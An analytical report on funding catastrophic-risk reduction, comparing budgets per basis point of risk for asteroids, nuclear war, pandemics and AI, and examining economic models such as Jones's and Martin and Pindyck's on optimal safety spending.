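| Nuclear war, $2.7 billion | $5.3 million | $280 million | $270 million |
| Pandemics, narrow count, $1.9 billion | $8.3 million | $1.2 billion | $5.7 million |
| Pandemics, all preparedness, $230 billion | $1 billion | $150 billion | $690 million |
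| Extreme warming, $80 million | – | – | $8 million |
| AI, $1.9 billion | $7 million | $39 million | $1.9 million |
| AI, using experts' 2022 estimates | $1.3 million | $5 million | – |

The asteroid budget is NASA's average for 2024 to 2030. The narrow pandemic count covers only two American programmes, BARDA and Project BioShield, so the worldwide figure is higher. The AI budget leaves out safety work inside AI companies, and including it could raise every AI figure several-fold.

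Spending does not consistently follow risk. Nuclear war, pandemics and AI each receive a similar amount per basis point of mass-death risk, $5 million to $8 million, but this is partly coincidence. The AI figure would have been about $2 million in 2025, and the pandemic figure is 120 times higher if all preparedness spending is included. Per basis point of extinction risk, AI receives about a seventh as much as nuclear war and a thirtieth as much as pandemics, even when pandemic spending is defined narrowly.

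Spending on AI safety per basis point of risk depends heavily on the estimate of the risk. At 25%, the top of the range that heads of leading AI companies have given, AI safety gets about $760,000 per basis point, roughly 1/200 of what asteroid defence gets for civilisation-threatening impacts. At LeCun's figure of less than 0.01%, it gets at least $1.9 billion, or 13 times as much as asteroid defence. The two are equal if the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 0.13%, which is almost exactly the sceptics' estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. Someone who agrees with the sceptics has no reason, on this measure, to think AI safety is underfunded compared with asteroid defence.

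These ratios also make successful programmes look wasteful, because forecasters estimate the risk that remains after people have taken precautions. If a $1 billion programme cuts a risk from 1% to 0.1%, its spending per basis point of risk rises from $10 million to $100 million. A high figure can therefore mean either that a field has too much money or that it has used its money well.

### The rule for the last dollar

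A budget is well divided when moving a dollar from one danger to another would not reduce the total expected harm. Suppose there are two dangers. Let *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub> be the losses they would cause, and let *P*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) and *P*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) be their probabilities after spending *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. The total expected harm is

*L*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *L*<sub>2</sub>*P*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>).

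If the last dollar spent on asteroids prevents $2 of expected harm and the last dollar spent on AI prevents $5, moving a dollar from asteroids to AI prevents another $3. The funder should keep moving money until the two are equal:

−*L*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>1</sub>′(*x*<sub>1</sub>) = −*L*<sub>2</sub>*P*<sub>2</sub>′(*x*<sub>2</sub>),

where *P*′ is the change in probability from one more dollar, a negative number. The same condition holds for any number of dangers. A danger gets nothing if even its first dollar would prevent less harm than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

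Under this rule, the size of the risk affects spending only through the slope. Two dangers can be equally likely and equally bad but deserve very different budgets if money reduces one easily and barely affects the other. Any claim about proportionality therefore requires an assumption about how risk falls as spending rises.

### Logarithmic and exponential returns

Suppose first that each doubling of spending lowers a catastrophe's probability by the same number of percentage points, and that this number is proportional to its original probability *p*. The probability then falls with the logarithm of spending, so the next dollar reduces it by *cp*/*x*, where *x* is current spending and *c* is the same constant for every catastrophe. If the catastrophes would cause equal losses, the next dollar prevents the same expected loss everywhere only when *p*/*x* is the same for all of them. Spending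 should then be proportional to risk, so a catastrophe 100 times as likely should get 100 times as much money.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that logarithmic returns are a good first approximation for fields with many separate problems. People tend to solve the cheap and valuable problems first, and the rest vary widely in difficulty. As evidence, he pointed out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has stayed roughly steady even though spending on research has grown exponentially. But developing drugs is not much like preventing a catastrophe that has never happened.

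Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than this pattern implies when a field is new, and lower when little work remains. He cites a study in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature scientific fields, but with its square root in new ones. If risk reduction also grew with the square root of spending, the best budget would be proportional to the square of the risk. A young field such as AI safety could then deserve more than a share proportional to its risk.

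The exponential case leads to a very different answer. Suppose that every extra sum *k* cuts whatever risk remains by the same fraction, to about 37% of its previous level. The remaining risk is then

*P* = *p*e<sup>−*x*/*k*</sup>,

and the next dollar reduces it by *P*/*k*. If *k* is the same for two dangers, the last dollars are equally useful when the remaining risks are equal. Solving for the budgets gives

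*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub> = *k* ln(*p*<sub>2</sub>/*p*<sub>1</sub>).

A danger that starts out 100 times as large as another should therefore get *k* ln 100, or about 4.6*k*, more than the smaller one, no matter how much the smaller one gets. Suppose the dangers start at 1% and 0.01%, and *k* is $1 billion. A funder with $2 billion should spend it all on the larger danger. One with $10 billion should spend $7.3 billion on the larger and $2.7 billion on the smaller. Dividing the $10 billion in proportion to the starting risks would give the smaller danger only $0.1 billion and leave nearly seven times as much total risk.

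Naval planners face a version of this problem when they search for a stationary target. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (Hong, 2022) traces the theory of such searches to work by Koopman in the 1940s. If the chance of missing the target falls exponentially with effort, searchers should start where the target is most likely to be and move to the next area only when repeated failure has made the two equally promising. Asteroid surveys resemble this quite closely because the number of objects is limited and the remaining ones get harder to spot.

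The next table compares four assumptions, including Parson's formula with *a* = 1.

| How money reduces the risk | Best budget for a danger 100 times as large |
|---|---|
| The reduction grows with the square root of spending | 10,000 times as much |
| The reduction grows with the logarithm of spending | 100 times as much |
| The remaining risk halves whenever spending doubles | 10 times as much |
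| Each extra *k* cuts the remaining risk to 37% | 4.6*k* more |

The third row is consistent with Parson's result that spending should equal expected loss when *a* is 1, because his result uses the risk that remains after the spending. A danger that starts out 100 times as large as another and gets ten times the money ends up ten times as large, so spending is proportional to the remaining risk but not to the original one.

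Funders know these formulas are rough. Coefficient Giving has written that it tends to think of returns to grantmaking as "logarithmic by default", according to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*. But in 2021 it used a curve on which returns diminish more slowly for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. If that curve were used to divide money between two dangers, one 100 times as large as the other, the larger would get about 200,000 times as much. That result is unreliable because the comparison is far outside the range the curve was designed for.

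Proportional spending is a sensible starting point for someone who knows little about how money affects each danger, but a poor rule for anyone who knows more. Asteroid defence is probably closer to the exponential case and AI safety to the logarithmic one, so the right ratio of spending between them can't be calculated from a single curve.

### Tractability and room for more funding

Jones's model of AI risk allows for some danger that no amount of spending can reduce. The rest shrinks exponentially as spending rises, and only this part affects the best budget. If half the danger can't be reduced, the best budget halves under the logarithmic rule but falls by only 0.69*k* under the exponential rule.

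A problem that is expensive but possible to solve can also deserve either more or less money than an easier one, so the difficulty of AI safety is not enough to show that it should get less. Suppose *k* is $1 billion and the best budget for a danger is $2 billion, given what the money could do elsewhere. If each cut in risk costs twice as much, the best budget rises to about $2.6 billion, because the danger is still worth reducing and doing so takes more money. For a smaller danger with a best budget of $400 million, the same doubling reduces the best budget to zero.

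A field also needs people and projects that can use the money. AI safety seems to have had room for more funding in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main grant round but recommended about $63 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Another fund, which pays for research on AI systems that let people correct them, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The rejections are weak evidence, since many may have been deserved. The larger round is better evidence because evaluators recommended the grants.

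The smooth curves also fail when a project has a minimum size. NASA's asteroid telescope would find no asteroids if it were only half built, and a few million dollars could not develop a vaccine for a new virus and deliver it to billions of people. A funder then has to compare whole projects. Dividing money in strict proportion to risk could leave projects against two dangers half-finished when the same sum would have completed one.

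### Risks with a deadline

Money helps only if it arrives before the danger does, which is why delay matters much less for asteroids than for AI.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. If returns are logarithmic, the value of extra work on a danger is roughly its probability divided by the total resources people will devote to it before they need a solution. For example, suppose two equally likely dangers each receive $1 billion a year. If one would arrive in ten years, after $10 billion of work, and the other in 100 years, after $100 billion, an extra dollar today does ten times as much against the earlier one.

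He applied the formula to AI safety, comparing work for a world where human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work for one where it arrived 20 to 70 years later. He used estimates from five to eight colleagues at one institute. By their median answers, early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later problem would receive ten times as many resources in total. Multiplying these three ratios gives 3.3, so work on early arrival was about three times as valuable. A second model, in which today's work attracts more work later, instead made work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable. He warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

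Many experts now expect powerful AI sooner than they did in 2015, which strengthens the case for early spending. Organisations also need time to hire and make plans, so Coefficient Giving thinks money received today is worth more than the same amount in two years. This argument depends on organisations using the time to grow, since money that sits in a bank would achieve much less.

Gan reaches a similar conclusion about computing power inside an AI company. In his model, the danger lasts until AI surpasses the best human experts, about 18 months after it can automate coding. Safety knowledge reduces the danger for the rest of that period, so knowledge gained early helps for much longer. In his main scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% if the company takes extra computing power from customers and uses more of it for safety early on. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls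 to 14%. These figures depend on assumptions about a hypothetical company and are not forecasts. The case for starting early weakens if safety research becomes much more productive over time, for instance because researchers can study the dangerous systems themselves.

### When catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

The rule so far is for a fixed total budget that is small compared with the economy. Andrew Leigh observed in his lecture for the Australian Treasury that economists' standard tools work well for marginal changes but less well for unlikely, enormous events. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) examined what happens when protection costs a noticeable share of total consumption. They found that society should sometimes choose not to avert a catastrophe even though averting it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

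In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen, and each would halve future consumption. People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to avert either one, and averting either costs only 35%, so each project looks worthwhile by itself. But people would give up at most 60% to avert both, less than the 80% that the separate figures add up to. After giving up 40% for the first, they would give up only a third of what remained for the second. That is slightly less than its 35% cost, so they should avert only one of the two.

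For larger sets of catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck measure willingness to pay, which is the largest share of consumption people would give up forever to eliminate a danger. Call this share *w* and the actual cost *τ*, also a share of consumption. A number *η*, usually between 2 and 5, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The benefit and the cost in terms of wellbeing are

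*B* = (1 − *w*)<sup>1−*η*</sup> − 1 and *K* = (1 − *τ*)<sup>1−*η*</sup> − 1.

Society should avert the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s).

Martin and Pindyck summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply". The cost of each extra project comes out of consumption that earlier projects have already reduced. Once society has decided to avert catastrophe 1, it should avert catastrophe 2 only if *B*<sub>2</sub>/*K*<sub>2</sub> exceeds 1 + *B*<sub>1</sub>.

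The next table shows one of their examples, with *η* = 2. Catastrophe A costs a third of consumption to avert, and people would pay half. Catastrophes B and C each cost a fifth, and people would pay three-eighths.

| Catastrophes averted | 1 + benefits | Product of costs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| A and B | 2.6 | 1.88 | 1.39 |
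| B and C | 2.2 | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| A, B and C | 3.2 | 2.34 | 1.37 |

If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should choose A. But the best policy is to avert B and C, not A. Starting with the most worthwhile project and adding others in order would therefore miss the best combination.

Martin and Pindyck also applied their rule to seven real dangers, which did not include AI, using estimates they call speculative. With *η* = 2, society should avert a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With *η* = 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. All seven projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test in both cases.

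This result does little to justify today's small budgets. The narrow budgets for asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics, extreme warming and AI add up to about $7 billion a year, or 0.006% of world output, while the costs in Martin and Pindyck's list are 1% to 4% of consumption for each catastrophe. Even with *η* = 4 and all the other dangers averted, a cheap project would pass their test if its benefits were more than about 5.5 times its cost. The result matters much more for proposals to spend several percent of output on AI risk, because a country considering one could not assume that it should also pay for every other worthwhile programme.

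The model also assumes that people survive each catastrophe and consume less. A follow-up, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019), adds deaths and finds that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. Human extinction is different because nobody is left to benefit from other precautions. If AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity first, protection against a later asteroid is worth 10% less. Reducing one extinction risk therefore makes reducing the others more worthwhile, though the effect is small unless one of the risks is very large.

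### Dangers that affect one another

A table with one row for each danger can't show how work on one danger affects another. Safeguards on AI models, for example, may prevent a pandemic. Suppose engineered pandemics have a 3.3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, as Ord estimated, and a third of that risk depends on help from AI. A safeguard that stopped half of the AI-assisted attacks would remove 0.55 percentage points of risk. That reduction should count whether the safeguard's cost appears in the AI budget or the pandemic budget.

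Martin and Pindyck group dangers by the policy that prevents them. If one set of measures would stop both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, they treat the two as a single catastrophe with a combined probability. The same approach works for measures that only partly reduce each danger. Grouping dangers makes more sense than choosing the best budget for each one separately, which could mean paying twice for the same protection or rejecting a measure because its benefit against either danger alone doesn't justify its cost.

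Precautions can also create dangers. A country that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might be able to push one towards it. *Risks from asteroids* argues that this would not be a serious concern as long as several independent institutions could divert a threatening asteroid. In AI, research meant to make systems safer can also make them more capable. The rule for the last dollar still applies, but the benefit has to include these side effects, which can make it negative.

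### The Belief-Consistency Letter

Advocates sometimes use budget ratios to infer what governments believe. In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* (2025), Knight Lee told policymakers that anyone who spends 8,000 times less on AI alignment than on the military must believe that AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than military risk. Lee assumed that military risk for a powerful country is no worse than an 8% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. Dividing by 8,000 gives an AI risk of 0.001%. The median superforecaster put that risk at 2.1%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%.

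The letter also argues that if there is even a 0.05% chance that you would accept a 2% risk after studying the question further, your estimate today should be at least 0.05% × 2%, or 0.001%. Believing in a lower risk therefore requires at least 99.95% confidence that most of the experts are wrong. This part is sound, and it is a useful warning to anyone who dismisses AI risk as practically zero.

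Lee's budget ratio is out of date. It compared about $800 billion of American military spending with about $0.1 billion of AI safety funding worldwide. With $1.9 billion for AI safety, the ratio falls to about 420, and the implied AI risk rises to 0.02%. The comparison also mixes one country's military spending with global AI safety funding. The US government's AI safety body gets $11 million, about 1/73,000 of the military budget. The implied risk is far below the superforecasters' estimate under any of these ratios, so correcting the figures would not refute the argument.

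Its logic is weaker. One reader called the opening claim a non sequitur, because the right ratio of spending on two causes need not match the ratio of the risks. Another objected that governments know how to buy military strength, but it isn't clear how to buy AI safety. Lee replied with the example of a country whose enemies have built drone swarms that can destroy its tanks and ships. Even though nobody knows how to stop the swarms, the country would spend money exploring every possible defence rather than slash its military budget. Lee added that if there is a 50% chance that money reduces AI risk as effectively as it reduces military risk, then the expected effect of spending on AI risk is at least half as large.

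The reply answers the claim that uncertainty justifies spending almost nothing well, but it doesn't establish how much to spend. When the reader pressed the point, Lee agreed that a budget eventually needs concrete plans and suggested better security at AI companies, research grants, public education and a reserve to compensate people if governments had to shut AI down. The objection is also somewhat weaker now, because donors have since found many more projects they want to support.

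Lee recognised the main assumption in a footnote, which says that a 10% increase in either budget should reduce its risk by a similar percentage. With that assumption, spending should indeed be proportional to risk. Without it, Parson's formula gives

ratio of budgets = ratio of *a* × ratio of expected losses,

where *a* is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending. If the military risk is 8% and the AI risk is 2.1%, the losses differ by a factor of about four. A budget ratio of 420 is then correct only if *a* is more than 100 times as large for the military. Lee would call that absurdly lopsided. But in the exponential case, *a* equals *x*/*k*, so a much bigger budget automatically has a much bigger *a*. A 1% increase means $8 billion for the military and $19 million for AI safety, and it would be strange if the two had the same percentage effect.

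Comparing what the next $1 billion would do in each area is more useful. If $1 billion for AI safety removed 1% of the AI risk, that risk would fall by 0.021 percentage points. Another $1 billion for the military, which would raise its budget by one-eighth of a percent, would have to remove about 0.27% of the military risk to match that. That seems unlikely, so moving the money to AI safety would be worthwhile. If the $1 billion removed only 0.1% of the AI risk, the military would have to remove only 0.027% of its own, which is quite plausible. The letter's case for more AI safety spending therefore depends on how much risk the money would remove, as well as on how likely policymakers think an AI catastrophe is.

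## Economic models: how much to spend on AI risk

A country can decide how much to spend on AI risk by asking what its people would give up to be safer, without looking at its other budgets. In the best-known model of this kind, Jones's baseline result is that the United States should spend 15.8% of its GDP every year for a decade. That is about $4.9 trillion a year, or 2,600 times what donors and two governments expect to commit to AI safety in 2026. At the 1% risk of extinction he assumes, spending that much would cost more than it is worth, but much smaller increases are easier to defend.

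### The basic trade-off

Jones imagines a typical person who divides her income between consumption and reducing AI risk. AI arrives whatever she does, and it poses a one-time risk of killing everyone at the end of a period of about ten years. She cares only about herself, so she gives no weight to future generations.

Let *y* be her income, *x* what she spends on reducing the risk, and *δ*(*x*) the probability of extinction after that spending. Her wellbeing from consumption is *u*, the value of the rest of her life is *V*, and *β* reduces *V* because it comes later. She chooses *x* to maximise

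*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))*βV*.

She should keep spending until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts exactly as much as the lower risk helps. If *s* is the share of her income that she spends on the risk, this condition becomes

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

The first factor, *η*, is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself, and the third is the value of the rest of her life, measured in years of consumption. This is essentially Parson's formula for the right budget, with her own life as the loss.

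For a rough answer, Jones picks a low value for each factor. He assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, and that the risk is 1%. A $10 million life is worth about 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so she should spend nearly 1.8% of her income.

### The calibrated results

Effectiveness changes as spending grows, so Jones also needs a curve. He uses

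*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*<sub>0</sub> + *φδ*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*αNx*</sup>,

where *δ*<sub>0</sub> is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, *N* is the number of people paying, and *α* measures how well the money works. In the baseline, the starting risk is 1% and money can remove at most half of it. Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that half, which Jones describes in his slides as cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He values the remaining life of a 40-year-old at $7.5 million instead of $10 million, because she will be 50 when the danger arrives.

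The table shows how the best budget changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
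| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget is largest when spending is moderately effective at reducing AI risk. There is less reason to spend if it does little to reduce the risk, and a smaller sum is enough if it is very effective.

These results come from a March 2025 draft. The abstract of the chapter's final version, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), gives the same main figures but a time frame of "the next decade or two" for the danger to arrive. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, still give the baseline as around 16% of GDP.

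Because every input is uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations. He drew the starting risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, with every value in each range equally likely. He varied the effectiveness of spending and the length of the period as well. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%.

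The zeros come from cases where even the first dollar isn't worth spending. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1.

Here *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years of spending, and *W* is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If spending were a fifth as effective, the left side would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the starting risk were 0.1%.

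Optimal spending fell between zero and 1% of GDP in fewer than 2% of the simulations. On this curve, the first 1% of GDP is only slightly more effective per dollar than the next 1%, so if any spending is worthwhile, a large amount usually is too.

### Counting ten years of costs

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of $56,000 every year for ten years costs a person about $88,000 and lowers her risk of being killed by AI by a third of a percentage point. At $7.5 million per life, that reduction is worth about $25,000.

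Jones's equation mismatches units because it uses ten years of spending to lower the risk but counts only one year of lost consumption as a cost. Counting all ten years of lost consumption divides the benefit per dollar by ten. The left side of the test for zero spending then falls from 3 to 0.3, so the best baseline budget is zero. Most of the simulations would also give zero.

The model can still support large budgets if the risk is higher. Multiplying the starting risk by ten exactly offsets the correction, so the 15.8% result applies to a risk of 10% and the 8.3% result to a risk of 5%. If the other baseline assumptions stay the same, the best budget is zero for any risk below about 2.4%. The AI Impacts survey's median of 5% is above that threshold, while the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk by 2100 is far below it.

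The rough calculation holds up better. If 1.8% is the share of one year's income, spreading it over ten years gives 0.18% a year, or about $56 billion for the United States. The result is not zero because the calculation assumes that each 1% increase in spending has the same percentage effect however small the budget is. This assumption makes the first few billion dollars extremely effective, whereas on the exponential curve they are hardly more effective per dollar than the next trillion.

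### The Covid-19 benchmark

Jones uses the pandemic to argue that such sums aren't absurd. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP when people limited their activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

The comparison shows that a rich country can give up several percent of its income for a year, but it is weaker evidence of how much a country should give up. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was fairly short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper with two colleagues, he calculated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid Covid deaths altogether. The 0.3% risk also doesn't measure what the sacrifice achieved, because it counts people who died despite the precautions rather than the deaths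 the precautions prevented.

The benchmark also conflicts with the value of a life that Jones uses elsewhere. Suppose the lost output did remove a 0.3% risk of death. With GDP per person at about $85,000, a 4% loss is $3,400 each, which implies a value of about $1.1 million per life instead of $10 million. Covid mostly killed old people, who had fewer years left, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Scaled up to a 1% AI risk, the Covid figures justify spending about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years.

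Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised another difficulty in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* During Covid, people could see the deaths and knew roughly what precautions would cost, but the danger from AI and the way to invest against it are both less clear. He suggested climate change as another comparison. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on it, though much of that money buys things people would want anyway.

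### How well the money would work

No data support the effectiveness figure. Lashkari put question marks beside the 0.01 in the rough calculation, and Jones listed evidence on effectiveness among the open questions in his July 2025 slides.

Jones responds by trying almost every possible value, with a year's GDP ($31 trillion) eliminating anywhere from 0% to 99% of the removable risk. This is a reasonable way to show how much the answer depends on the assumption, but treating every value as equally likely is itself a guess. The range also describes the effect of spending the full $31 trillion, while governments need to know the effect of the first few billion.

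Those first few billion dollars could easily reduce risk by more than the baseline curve implies. On that curve, spending $1.9 billion a year for ten years lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.0002 percentage points. To be worthwhile for Americans alone, the same spending would have to lower it by about 0.00075 points, for example from 1% to 0.99925%. That is a modest reduction, though no experiment could confirm that the field had achieved it.

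Newer models measure spending on safety differently. Gan counts what an AI company's customers lose when it moves computing power to safety research. In his main scenario, they give up about two months' worth of AI services, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 24 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the whole country gives up a year's GDP to lower that chance by a quarter of a percentage point. Gan and Jones both assumed how effective safety work would be, so the large gap between their results reflects how little anyone knows about its effectiveness.

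### Whether the value of a life scales up to extinction

Chevalier questions whether people value preventing extinction as much as the combined value of the individual lives it would save. Her rough calculation from asteroid spending suggests that the American government acts as though they value it much less. People could also value it more, since many care about what happens after they die. Counting just one future generation, the same size as the present one, nearly doubled Jones's baseline budget.

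Economists also estimate the value of a life from much smaller risks. A worker might accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000, but few people could pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance, because that is more than most people earn in a year. Jones partly accounts for this by assuming that each additional dollar of lost consumption hurts more than the one before.

The $10 million figure looks strange to people who give to charity, because some charities save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. A reader pointed this out in the comments on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post about Jones's work. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who already use the official value when deciding how to protect Americans. This reasoning applies to a government choosing between AI safety and its citizens'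 consumption, but a donor trying to save as many lives as possible should still compare AI safety with the $5,000 charities.

People might even become less willing to pay for prevention as the danger grows. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models how extinction risk affects patience. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but extinction would kill the children too, so a higher risk makes everyone care less about the future. This could help explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes, but it doesn't show that they should spend so little.

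### Who pays and who benefits

In Jones's model, everyone pays the same share and everyone is protected, but real countries can wait for others to pay. Chevalier points out that people who stayed at home during Covid mainly protected themselves, and that governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. A country that paid to prevent extinction, however, would protect everyone else as much as its own citizens.

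This explains low spending better than it justifies it. A measure that is worth its cost to Americans alone is worth funding even if other countries contribute nothing. For measures that are too expensive for one country, Shulman and Thornley suggest sharing the cost. Their example is a $1 trillion project that lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By their conservative estimates, the project would be worth its cost to a group of countries but not to the United States alone.

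AI companies have a similar problem. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), Jones compares them to players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do what is best for themselves and end up worse off together. A company may keep racing because it thinks that slowing down won't prevent a disaster and that it is safer than its rivals.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this mathematically. The company that deploys powerful AI first gets the prize, but a catastrophe would ruin both companies. The expected loss is the same whether a company comes first or second, so its size doesn't affect the decision to race. Rivals may therefore deploy AI even when the expected result is negative for both. The paper concludes that voluntary coordination wouldn't be enough. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue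 on safety research, which would make every company contribute.

### Whether the field could use the money

One percent of American GDP is about $310 billion, roughly 160 times the outside funding expected for AI safety in 2026. Even if funding tripled every year, it would take nearly five years to reach that level, half of the model's ten-year period. Coefficient Giving already has more promising projects than its staff can assess, and a sudden, large increase in funding would probably pay for much worse work.

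Safety spending could grow faster by buying computing power than by hiring new researchers, though people would still have to design the experiments. If a fifth of the roughly $240 billion that leading developers may be investing in research capacity went to safety, safety research would receive $48 billion.

Besides funding research, a country could reduce AI risk by slowing development and accepting lower income for a while. The losses from Covid were similar, since most of the 4% of GDP lost was activity that people gave up. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the danger would affect how fast AI advances, so Jones's separation of safety spending from the speed of development is artificial.

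The income lost by slowing down could be very large. In an earlier model, Jones calculated what one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI would otherwise raise economic growth to 10% a year. People who still benefit a lot from extra consumption as they get richer should accept a 33% risk, but those who soon have most of what they want should accept 2% or less. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even the second group should accept about 25%. For people who expect such benefits, measures that make AI safer without delaying it are worth much more than a general slowdown.

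### Adding concern for foreigners

A 2026 extension of Jones's model drops the assumption that people are completely selfish. A person in the model divides her income among her own consumption, foreign aid that saves lives, and AI safety. Countries' current spending on life-saving aid shows how much they value foreigners' lives. AI safety would protect about 8 billion people, nearly all of them foreigners to any one country. Including them raises the rough estimate of how much to spend on AI safety from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%.

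That increase requires very little altruism, equivalent to an American valuing each foreign life at roughly a twentieth of her own. The aid figures could still overstate how much people value foreign lives, because countries also give aid for diplomatic reasons and the extension focuses on programmes that survived recent cuts. The extension also keeps the 0.01 effectiveness figure, and if AI safety spending achieved nothing, caring about more people wouldn't justify any of it.

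### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis and the current budget

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need a special model to justify spending more on catastrophes. They estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Of the $646 billion benefit they calculate for their package of measures, about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. That is more than the package would cost, so the case for it doesn't depend on caring about future generations.

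Very little of Shulman and Thornley's package is for AI. They allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, an average of $1 billion a year. Donors alone now expect to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Their calculation supports a great deal of new spending on pandemics, but it can't show that AI safety needs more than it already gets.

The next table converts the estimates into dollars, with American GDP at $31 trillion.

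| Estimate | Share of US GDP | Amount per year | Relative to $1.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline as published | 15.8% | $4.9 trillion | 2,600 times |
| Jones, average of simulations | 8.1% | $2.5 trillion | 1,300 times |
| Foreign-aid extension | 4% | $1.2 trillion | 650 times |
| Jones, rough calculation | 1.8% | $560 billion | 290 times |
| Jones, "straightforward to justify" | 0.33% | $100 billion | 50 times |
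| Rough calculation spread over ten years | 0.18% | $56 billion | 30 times |
| Shulman and Thornley, all three dangers | 0.13% | $40 billion | 20 times |
| Shulman and Thornley, AI only | 0.003% | $1 billion | half |

The figure of $100 billion a year comes from Jones's August 2025 slides and is more believable than his model's main results. Over ten years, the spending would total $1 trillion. The benefit to Americans alone would justify that cost if the spending lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, or one twenty-fifth of a 1% risk.

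The last column compares what one country should spend with what donors and two governments provide for the whole world, so it understates the United States' own shortfall. The American government's AI safety body gets $11 million a year, about 1/9,000 of the $100 billion. But the column also leaves out safety work inside AI companies. If every leading developer devoted the same share to safety as Anthropic did in one week in July, that work would come to $14 billion a year, and $100 billion would be only about six times current spending.

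## Cost-effectiveness estimates: the price of reducing each risk

The case for spending more to prevent a catastrophe depends on how much risk the money would remove. Several researchers have estimated this, and their figures imply a cost for each basis point (0.01 percentage points) of extinction risk removed. In the best-known set of estimates, that cost ranges from $10 billion for AI to $36 quadrillion for asteroids.

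Two benchmarks help in judging these prices. A basis point (0.01 percentage points) of extinction risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive, about 34,000 of them American. At $10 million per life, preventing the American deaths alone would justify spending $340 billion to remove that risk. A donor who could instead save lives through health charities for $5,000 each should pay at most $4 billion, unless she also counts future generations.

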